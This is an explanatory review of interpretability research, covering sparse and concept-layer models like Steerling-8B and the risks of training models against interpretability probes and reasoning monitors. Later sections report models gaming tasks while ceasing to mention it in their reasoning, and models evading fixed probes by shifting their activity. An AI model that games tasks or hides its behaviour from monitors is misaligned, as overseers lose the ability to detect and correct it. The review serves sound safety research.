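In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron has a connection to every number in the layer it reads from. One hypothesis is that neurons are hard to interpret because these dense connections involve each of them in many unrelated computations. OpenAI researchers acted on this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which Gao and colleagues review. They trained transformers under a strong limit on the number of connections. In its simplest form, such a limit is

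$$\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta\|_0 \le K$$

where $L$ is the usual language-modelling loss, $\|\theta\|_0$ is the number of weights that are not zero, and $K$ is the number allowed. The limit applies throughout training. Pruning, the older method, deletes weights from a finished network that has already spread its computations over all of them. A network that trains with few connections has to use them selectively from the start.

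Sparse connections make a circuit easier to find because they leave fewer paths to trace. As a rough calculation, if each neuron takes 1,000 inputs, tracing an output back through three layers gives $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, possible paths. With ten inputs per neuron, there are 1,000 paths, few enough for a researcher to follow, removing connections one by one and keeping those whose removal changes the answer. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse training produces compact circuits that people can interpret.

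OpenAI researchers found that making a model's weights sparser made it easier to interpret but less capable, and that the method was difficult to scale. Sparse models are also inefficient on current hardware, so they require more computation.

The researchers therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together and connected their internal representations with linear maps, so that a feature in the sparse model could label part of the dense model's activity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for changing language models through their internals, that forcing a mechanism into a sparse form can hide components that belong to it. The sparse model itself avoids this problem, because a weight of zero transmits nothing, but using it to explain a dense model brings the problem back, because the dense model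 may do part of its work in a way the sparse model can't represent.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs kept the dense transformer and added a layer of concepts at the end. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

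At each position, the transformer produces a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes this vector straight to the output layer, which turns it into a score for every possible token. Madsen and colleagues first split it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

The known part $\hat{k}$ covers 33,732 labelled concepts, each with a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction $K_i$. The unknown part $\hat{u}$ works the same way but has 101,196 concepts that the model develops during training without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at any position.

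The output layer is linear, so the score for token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output layer's weight vector for that token. Suppose the token is "goal" and the concept "football" has a strength of 0.8. If its direction adds 2.5 to the score at full strength, it contributes 2.0. Say that "business planning" contributes 0.3, the unknown concepts 1.2 and the residual 0.5. The total is 4.0, and anyone can work out that the score would be 2.0 without "football".

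The split is exact by definition. The residual is the difference between $h$ and the two concept parts, so the three always add up to the vector that the transformer would have passed on anyway. The sum would be just as exact with 33,732 random directions, so exactness doesn't show that the concepts mean anything. That depends on how the model was trained, as does how much the output depends on the concepts. Training includes dropping the residual at random, at a rate of 0.1 at first and 0.3 later, which discourages the model from relying on it.

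### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define what an explanation has to satisfy before they call a model inherently interpretable:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the predicted change in the score and $\Delta\ell_y$ the actual one, then $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$ for some small tolerance $\xi$.
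3. Validity: the change is of a kind that training prepared the model for.
4. Interpretation: the description of each variable accurately states what it encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a set fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern cause and effect, while interpretation and coverage concern meaning. A model can satisfy one group of conditions and fail the other. Concept leakage, for example, violates only the interpretation condition, because the numbers correctly predict what happens when someone removes the concept but the concept's label is incomplete.

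Steerling-8B satisfies agreement exactly if someone edits only a concept's contribution at the last step. Guide Labs' software instead steers the text towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the activity at many layers. Later layers then transform what was added, so the simple sum no longer predicts the result.

The first version of the model also failed on validity. It had never been trained with concept directions added, and about a third of the less frequent concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers added their directions. They then trained the model for four short phases on text with concept directions added, which improved steering. A language model scored the results for 72 concepts, giving up to 2 points for the presence of the concept and up to 2 for the quality of the writing. The harmonic mean of the two scores rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Putting the concept's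 name and description in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the earlier version.

Suppressing a concept exposed a flaw in the directions. When the researchers subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the direction had been lowering their scores. The software now subtracts a concept's effect only from the words it makes more likely. This prevents suppression from boosting unrelated words, but the label still doesn't describe everything the direction does.

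### Labels for 1.5 trillion tokens

No existing set of concepts was large enough, so Guide Labs built one. Its researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each chunk, which produced 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labeled the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with the resulting concepts.

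The labels are rough. A language model rated how well they fitted new text at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, and judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and to be incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the machine-made names at an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that other people had written. The names therefore describe groups of words well, but the study can't show that a variable inside Steerling-8B matches its name, because it tested the library and not the model.

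Training combines four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The first is the ordinary loss for filling in masked tokens. The concept loss compares the model's concepts with the labels. Since a label applies to a whole chunk and not to a particular word, the model first combines its estimates $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ over the masked tokens $t$ in the chunk:

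$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

If three tokens have estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chunk's estimate is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Under this formula, a single token with an estimate near 1 is enough for the chunk to match a positive label.

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known, labelled concepts miss, leaving little for the residual. The independence loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$ penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, but as with concept whitening, they can still depend on each other in other ways.

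To limit leakage, the software often replaces the model's own concept estimates with the true labels during training. When the researchers phased out this substitution completely while pretraining a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept the true labels half of the time. Capability stayed the same, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem.

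### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues estimated how much the concept layer reduces capability by training four families of models: autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family, they fitted the lowest loss achievable with an amount of computation $C$ to a power law, $\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$. A more negative exponent $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster as computation grows. They used a second formula to estimate the value that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

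| Family | Exponent, no concepts | Exponent, with concepts | Floor, no concepts | Floor, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 | 1.94 |

The researchers conclude that the concept layer has a small, fixed effect on scaling. The exponents show no sign of a growing penalty. With each tenfold increase in computation, the models with concepts gain about 2% on the ordinary ones in the autoregressive family and about 4% in the diffusion family. The researchers don't consider this a real advantage, because the concept library is the same size in every model. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which handicaps them, but only 4% at 8 billion parameters.

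The floors are harder to believe, because they would mean that adding concepts eventually lets a language model predict text far better than it otherwise could. More likely, the experiments were too small to locate the floor. For the diffusion models with concepts, the 90% interval for the floor runs from about 0.14 to 2.47.

The study compares ordinary models and models with concepts over only a tenfold range of computation, although the paper describes it as covering three orders of magnitude. The ordinary models used between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, and the models with concepts used between $10^{19}$ and $3 \times 10^{20}$. Only Steerling-8B, at $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, extends the study to a much larger scale, and Guide Labs trained no ordinary model of that size on the same data. The loss predicted for Steerling-8B from the small experiments was 2.61, and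 the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close for a model with about 250 times the computation of the largest experiment, but the prediction concerns only interpretable models, so it doesn't show how much better an opaque version would have been.

The alternative is to compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers. These are average percentage scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

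| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or 11%, below the other base models' average of 57.8, but those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues infer that a model can be both interpretable and competitive. After instruction training, however, the gap to the average is 12 points, or about a quarter, and the comparison models are not recent.

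The comparison can't separate the effect of interpretability from the effects of other differences between the models. More computation or better choices about masking would have improved Steerling-8B. Late in pretraining, the software hid so much of the text that the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell to 29.8%, when guessing would give 25%. Further training with lighter masking, on a mixture with more mathematics and code, raised it to 46.4%. These changes were unrelated to concepts. The table is consistent with a concept layer that barely lowers scores, and also with one that lowers them by several points.

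A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how much strict interpretability would reduce capability. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the residual, so that every prediction had to pass through the known and unknown concepts. Its loss was clearly higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's improvement over chance. Even this version could use over 100,000 unnamed concepts, so a language model restricted to named concepts would presumably do even worse. Because of this result, they kept the residual, and the small reduction in capability they report is therefore for a model in which information can bypass the concept layer.

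This helps reconcile their claim with the view of Zhang and colleagues, who write that concept bottlenecks and weight-sparse transformers "typically underperform" opaque models on large, complex tasks. Their survey cites only one paper, from 2024, for this and doesn't cover Steerling-8B. But the loss of capability in sparse transformers and the experiment without a residual both support their view. Gao and colleagues are more hopeful about combining interpretability with performance. In their survey, they count designs with a side channel as interpretable, but note that these designs give up some faithfulness to keep their capability.

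### Does interpretability improve with scale?

The more surprising claim about Steerling-8B is that larger models become easier to understand. Madsen and colleagues measured four properties of the models with concepts, and all four improved with more computation in both the autoregressive and diffusion families. They then predicted Steerling-8B's results using two kinds of curve fitted to the small diffusion models, one based on computation alone and the other on parameters and training tokens separately.

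| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept-token alignment (maximum 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The first two measures are training losses, and the third follows closely from the reconstruction loss. Larger models usually get better at what training rewards, but these goals could have conflicted with language modelling as the models grew, and they didn't. A lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean that people understand the model better.

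The concept loss of 0.002 looks tiny because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In the researchers' check of their labelling model, each chunk had about eight concepts. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $q = 8.3/33{,}732$, would have an average loss of about

$$q\,\big(1 + \ln(1/q)\big) \approx 0.0023$$

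The rounded figure for Steerling-8B is hardly lower. The model may well detect many concepts correctly, but this number and the close match with the prediction are both poor evidence for that.

A concept contribution of 0.876 is also easy to misread. For each prediction, it is

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

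which counts the unknown concepts together with the known ones. If the known concepts contributed 0.5 to a score, the unknown ones 6.5 and the residual 1, the result would be 0.875, although the labelled concepts had supplied only 6% of the total. The absolute values can mislead too. With a known part of 3, an unknown part of −3 and a residual of 1, the formula gives 0.86, even though the concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual. Madsen and colleagues don't report the share of the labelled concepts alone. In one of their smaller experiments, compressing the directions of the unknown concepts lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the unknown concepts evidently matter to this figure.

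Concept-token alignment comes closest to measuring whether the labels are right. For each concept, the researchers listed the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most, and a language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name. A rating of 3 means a partial match with many unrelated tokens, and a 4 means a good match with a little noise. No training loss directly targeted this property in the small models, so its improvement there is the best evidence for the claim. The measure is less independent of training for the final Steerling-8B, because the steering phases trained the model to favour a concept's typical words when the software added that concept's direction.

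Alignment may also have stopped improving early. The 1.5-billion-parameter test model had already reached an alignment of about 3.7. Steerling-8B used at least 200 times as much computation and scored 3.77, below both predictions. During its pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell to 3.73.

The independence loss, which is higher when the known and unknown parts overlap more, also got worse during that run. It stayed low for two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply as the masking became heavier and the model relied more on its own concept estimates. Further training reduced it to 1.55, but instruction training raised it again to 2.86. These changes probably reflect the training schedule more than scale, but they show that a larger training budget doesn't guarantee better figures.

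The fitted curves match the data too loosely to settle the question. Those based on computation explain between 49% and 75% of the variation among the small models. Those based on parameters and tokens explain between 62% and 94%, but the two kinds give different predictions for the independence loss. On that loss, Steerling-8B did better than the computation curve predicted and about two and a half times worse than the parameter-and-token curve predicted. Larger models mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while more data mainly improved alignment, so a developer with a fixed budget can't get the best result on every measure.

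All these measurements come from Guide Labs, which offers Steerling-8B to users through its platform. But the paper documents failures in detail, including the bad masking schedule and the steering problems.

### What lies below the concept layer

When "football" contributes 2.0 to the score for "goal", the explanation doesn't show why "football" was active. That depends on the 32 transformer layers below, which are as opaque as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim interpretability only for particular questions about an output.

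One of these questions is which words in the prompt mattered. A word's importance is defined as the effect of masking it, but the software uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. It therefore feeds the model vectors partway between the mask and the real word, while training included only the two endpoints. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that integrated gradients scores don't necessarily show how the output responds to a small change in the input, and using a baseline familiar from training doesn't remove that limit.

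To suggest which training texts an output came from, Steerling-8B's software finds the most similar chunks among about 11 billion, but similarity doesn't establish that a chunk caused the output. The model might have written the same sentence without having seen that chunk. A separate model produced the vectors for the training texts, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's activity into that format, so the search doesn't take place in Steerling-8B's own representation. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't estimate causal influence, which would take too much computation at this scale.

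PRISM, a design that Ley and colleagues published in 2026, builds the link to training data into its computation. It forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes with non-negative weights, and each prototype corresponds to a group of similar training examples. According to Madsen and colleagues, it finds relevant examples about 500 times faster than influence functions using the same memory, though at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B. A prototype's weight shows how much it contributed to a prediction, but finding out what the model would have done without the corresponding examples would still require retraining it.

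For the most capable models, the largest question is whether built-in interpretability survives the rest of their training. Steerling-8B's training ended with examples of good answers. It didn't include long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, or reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to earn rewards using information that its labelled concepts leave out. Madsen and colleagues list both as future work. Their concept library also reflects its source documents, so 38% of the concepts belong to science, while only about eight of the 33,732 labels are specifically relevant to alignment. Someone investigating whether such a model had deceived its user might find most of the evidence among the unknown concepts or in the residual.

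## What happens when a language model's own explanations are used to train it?

Guide Labs used labels for the text to train Steerling-8B's concepts, so training rewarded the model for identifying those concepts correctly. Developers of ordinary language models usually have a different reason to use explanations in training. They see something they dislike in a model's written reasoning or internal activity and want to train it away.

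Suppose a probe indicates that a model often lies to its users. The developers can use the probe to find the training examples that taught the model to lie, and remove or rewrite them. They can edit the model's internal activity during training, so that it learns less lying from those examples. Or they can use the probe in scoring, giving the model a higher score when its activity looks honest.

Scoring puts the most pressure on the explanation, because it makes the reading part of what training optimises. If $b$ is how often the model lies and $s$ is the share of lies that the probe detects, training minimises something like

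$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, b\, s$$

Halving $s$ lowers the second term as much as halving $b$, and training reduces whichever is easier to reduce. The right-reasons penalty for image classifiers has the same weakness, since a network can lower it by changing its heatmap. When developers use the probe only to clean the data or to choose which activity to edit, $s$ doesn't appear in the objective, so training doesn't reward the model for becoming harder to read.

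Anthropic used descriptions of a model's activity to search for the half-translated training examples that made it answer in Russian. The descriptions helped find bad data but never entered the loss. This use can still create some selection pressure towards models whose problems the tool misses if developers clean the data, retrain and check again until the tool finds nothing, because they will stop at the first model that passes. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training on interpretability tools to natural selection, in which each round removes the bad behaviours that the tools can catch and further training produces new ones. Repeated screening should have a similar effect, though a slower one.

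### Changing internal activity while the model learns

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can teach a model more than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security flaws, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One good test of interpretability methods, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is whether they can prevent this without changing the training data.

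Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning for such cases in 2025. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activity that correspond to the unwanted concept, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, the software removes the part of the activity $h$ that lies along each such direction $d$ (a vector of length 1):

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

The model then has to fit the examples without the concept. After training, the software stops removing anything and the model runs normally.

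The two-weight model from the discussion of classifiers shows why this can work. It has a genuine feature and a feature that stops predicting the label after training. If the software sets the second feature to zero throughout training, the weights are 0.909 and 0, and the score after the reversal is 0.909, compared with 0.763 for the penalty. But if an exact copy of the second feature remains, the model gives half its weight to the copy and the score after the reversal is 0, the same as with no intervention. The method therefore depends on finding every direction that carries the concept.

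Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, gives a reason to expect less trouble here than from penalizing the probe's reading. Training generally finds the easiest way to do well on a task. If the model can do well only by getting around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model can also do well in the way its developers want, the intervention only has to make the unwanted way harder than the wanted one. Nanda worked on concept ablation fine-tuning and reports only that it "seems to somewhat work".

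Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits such as flattery. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, software can extract such a direction from only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector from a finished model's activity to suppress the trait. They can also add a flattery vector during fine-tuning, which seems backwards because it makes the model more flattering while it learns.

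Suppose that fitting the training examples requires an activity of 1 along the flattery direction. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model's parameters change until they produce this value. If the software adds a vector that supplies the full 1 during training, the parameters don't need to change to produce it, and the flattery disappears when the software stops adding the vector. If the vector supplied only 0.6, the model would learn to produce the remaining 0.4 and would keep it after training.

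Concept ablation removes a trait during training and persona vectors add it, but in both cases learning the trait does little to improve the model's training performance. Both methods work only if someone suspects the trait in advance. If the task requires some of the trait, the finished model will do the task less well.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported what happened when a training signal accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how a penalty for "shortcuts" also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of gaming a task, also called reward hacking, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

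Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with gaming became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate gaming became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. Among the cases in which the model gamed a task, the share in which it did not mention doing so rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

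If the number of gamed tasks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent cases would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That drop of about a tenth is much smaller than the 61% drop in the words associated with gaming, so the model presumably wrote less about gaming even in the cases where it still mentioned it.

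In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning gaming. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in gaming, which could have happened without any penalty on the reasoning. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why.

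OpenAI had found the same kind of damage earlier. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak describes work by a colleague, Bowen Baker, which suggests that rewarding a model based on a monitor of its written reasoning makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Korbak adds that training could affect the reasoning even when nobody scores it, though it is unclear how much. Long reinforcement learning might also cause the reasoning to drift away from readable English.

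Could training reverse the damage? *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for reasoning that contains more information about its output. Let $P$ be the prompt, $R$ the reasoning, $A$ the output and $G$ a property of the output, such as whether it games the task. Then

$$I(R; A \mid P) = I(R; G \mid P) + I(R; A \mid P, G)$$

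The left side, which the proposal would maximise, is how much the reasoning reveals about the output as a whole. A monitor needs the first term on the right, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the property. Raising the total does not necessarily raise that term. Suppose an output varies in only two independent ways, each with two equally likely options: whether it games the task, and whether its program is in Python or Java. Reasoning that reveals only the language scores one bit, the same as reasoning that reveals only whether the output games the task. The paper's argument therefore depends on the assumption that training adds information to the reasoning and never removes any. The paper also notes that, in the extreme case, the model might copy its output into its reasoning.

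*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses the same quantity in a separate training phase, meant to restore the reasoning after other training has degraded it. This phase uses no task rewards, labels for good or bad behaviour, or verdicts from a monitor. The paper avoids verdicts partly because MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that using them directly as rewards can bring improvements that are limited or hold for only one monitor. Friedrich and colleagues had a similar problem with classifiers, where the corrected heatmaps looked best under the explanation method used in the penalty.

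### Rewarding a model through its internal features

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has used readings of a model's internal activity as rewards to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking every claim in a long answer with a web search is expensive, but a model's internal activity often contains information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even when the model's own statements about this are unreliable. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read this information from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

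The experiment started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. One probe learned to locate claims, and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, the software shows it separately to Gemma, which must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, score the retractions and corrections. The reward for reinforcement learning is this score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is readable and on topic.

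The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure is the sum of three effects:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections themselves fix or retract false claims | 13 |

Only the first effect would remain if someone used the trained model without the probes. The full system also generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose the best. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the total reduction doesn't depend on training against the probes. The monitoring caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model properly handled 58% of those,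 or about a third of all false claims.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had improved its score through shortcuts, such as making fewer claims. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, almost the same as the 63.6 before training. Its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed, and Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons. Gemini also graded the hallucinations in both training and the final evaluation, so any systematic errors it made could have inflated the result. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

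The probes' main advantage is their low cost. Using them to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064. The probes also worked better than asking the model, Gemma, to grade corrections itself. When the researchers sampled 256 corrections for each false claim and kept the best, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher.

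Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model so that the model being trained would not learn to fool the probes. The frozen copy processed the trained model's text, and the probes measured the copy's activity. Training could change the text but not the network being probed. Afterwards, the researchers ran the same probes on the trained model's own activity to choose among its corrections. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy, so the probes still worked on the model they had helped to train. The researchers did this check on a single run, and they acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

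*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a system of several agents that answer questions from retrieved documents. The reward comes from activity in the attention heads of a scoring model, which stays frozen while the agents learn. According to the paper, freezing the scoring model keeps the meaning of its scores from shifting during training.

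### Frozen and updated probes

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tried the riskier arrangement, in which the probe reads the same model that training is changing. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe is the only source of information about what the model should do differently. It gives each token's activity $h_t$ a score $z(h_t)$, which is positive if the activity indicates harmful or dishonest text. Training minimises

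$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The first term is zero once every score is at or below −1. The second keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those it gave before.

When the probe stayed fixed, the first term fell to zero but the models remained harmful. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests, stayed above 0.40. To see how this can happen, suppose the activity is a single number $h$, equal to 2 when the model lies and 0 when it is honest, and the probe computes $z = h - 1$. Subtracting 2 from the activity in both cases gives 0 for lies and −2 for honest answers. Both then satisfy $z \le -1$, so the penalty is zero, but the model can lie as often as before. Lies and honest answers are still as far apart as they were, so a new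 probe could easily separate them.

The researchers therefore kept updating the probe during training, so that it followed such shifts. This reduced harmfulness and improved honesty. On 100 prompts from MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states, the honesty of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once. Scores on 100 prompts vary a good deal by chance, and the researchers used honesty on MASK to choose which stage of training to examine, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller. Performance on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original level.

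The models did not always improve in the way a developer would want. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful requests, and many answers, especially from Mistral 7B, were broken text. A probe can identify what training should avoid, but it doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. In the honesty experiments, however, the model answered coherently and challenged false premises.

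The researchers then trained new linear probes from scratch on the finished models. The table gives their AUROC, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Model and property | Original model | After training against one linear probe | After training against a set of non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

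These figures contradict Nanda's February prediction. He worried more about probes that developers retrain as the model trains than about fixed ones, because constant pressure from updated probes might leave the model with activity that no probe can read. He also expected updating the probes to make the training more effective, and the experiment supports this.

The most likely reason Goodfire's fixed probes worked when these failed is that Goodfire's read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained could not evade them by changing its own activity. But the two experiments also used the probe's score differently. Goodfire used it as a reward, while the ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers calculated how each change to the activity would alter the score and adjusted the model's parameters accordingly. Nanda suspects that a probe is harder to break when the model receives only a reward.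 A commenter on his post thinks reward-based training is worse, because whatever the model learns in order to avoid one probe is more likely to work against others too. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

### Should interpretability tools be training targets?

The case against this kind of training is older than these experiments. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2022 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Byrnes also quotes, calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Developers need those tools to detect when a model misbehaves, and on this view even a small amount of training against them makes them less useful for that, a loss that is hard to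 make up.

A commenter on Nanda's post explains why developers might have more reason to avoid training on a model's internal activity than on its outputs. If they train on the outputs and the bad ones disappear, they can still check the model's written reasoning. If they train on the reasoning too, they can still check the internal activity. If they also train on that activity and it no longer shows the problem, they have nothing left to check, so they can't tell whether the problem is gone or hidden.

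Nanda replies that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect proxy for what people want, and he sees no fundamental reason why outputs should be safe to train on but internals should not. Another commenter points out that the reward models used in ordinary training are much like probes on a language model's last layer, and using them has not obviously ruined interpretability. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues for training on interpretability because the alternative, editing a network's goals directly, requires far more knowledge. Finding a direction that is active when a model games a task is hard, but much easier than knowing which parameters to change.

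Nanda also questioned how much there was to lose. In February 2026 he did not trust any existing lie detector, and he considered the use of interpretability in companies' safety reports experimental. This point has since become weaker. By December, Lindsey was describing monitors that inspect internal activity as increasingly urgent, and a company that depends more on such monitors would lose more by damaging them.

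The most common compromise is to train on some tools and hold others back for testing. Google's case supports this principle, since the rise in silent gaming was visible only to people who examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. The new probes in the table partly test the principle for internal readings, because they were not used in training. But they were the same kind of tool as the probes that were used, and were trained on the same kind of examples. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* goes further, proposing that companies evaluate the version of a model from before it was trained on interpretability tools, trust the later version no more than the earlier one, and make the earlier version as widely available as the later one. However, evaluating the earlier version would miss faults that arise in the later training.

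Changing the training data avoids rewarding the model for how its internals read, and Anthropic's translated prompts show that internal readings can lead developers to something they can fix. A single investigation can't show how well the tools would work after many rounds of such fixes. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a related approach in which software improves a model's written instructions instead of its parameters. People read the finished instructions, then accept them, edit them, or change the training setup and start again. Nobody scores the instructions on how innocent they look while the software is writing them, so the process doesn't reward hiding anything in them.

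Byrnes agrees that straightforward training on interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but defends a version modelled on the brain. He thinks the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Someone can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system evidently responds to beliefs. But the reward mainly changes what the person wants, and doesn't directly rewrite the belief. A language model has no such separation, because it uses the same parameters for both. Byrnes offers no experiment, and concedes that a plan which escapes detection by chance would still earn rewards and become more common. Goodfire's frozen copy achieves part of this separation more simply, since the rewards can't change the network that the probes read.

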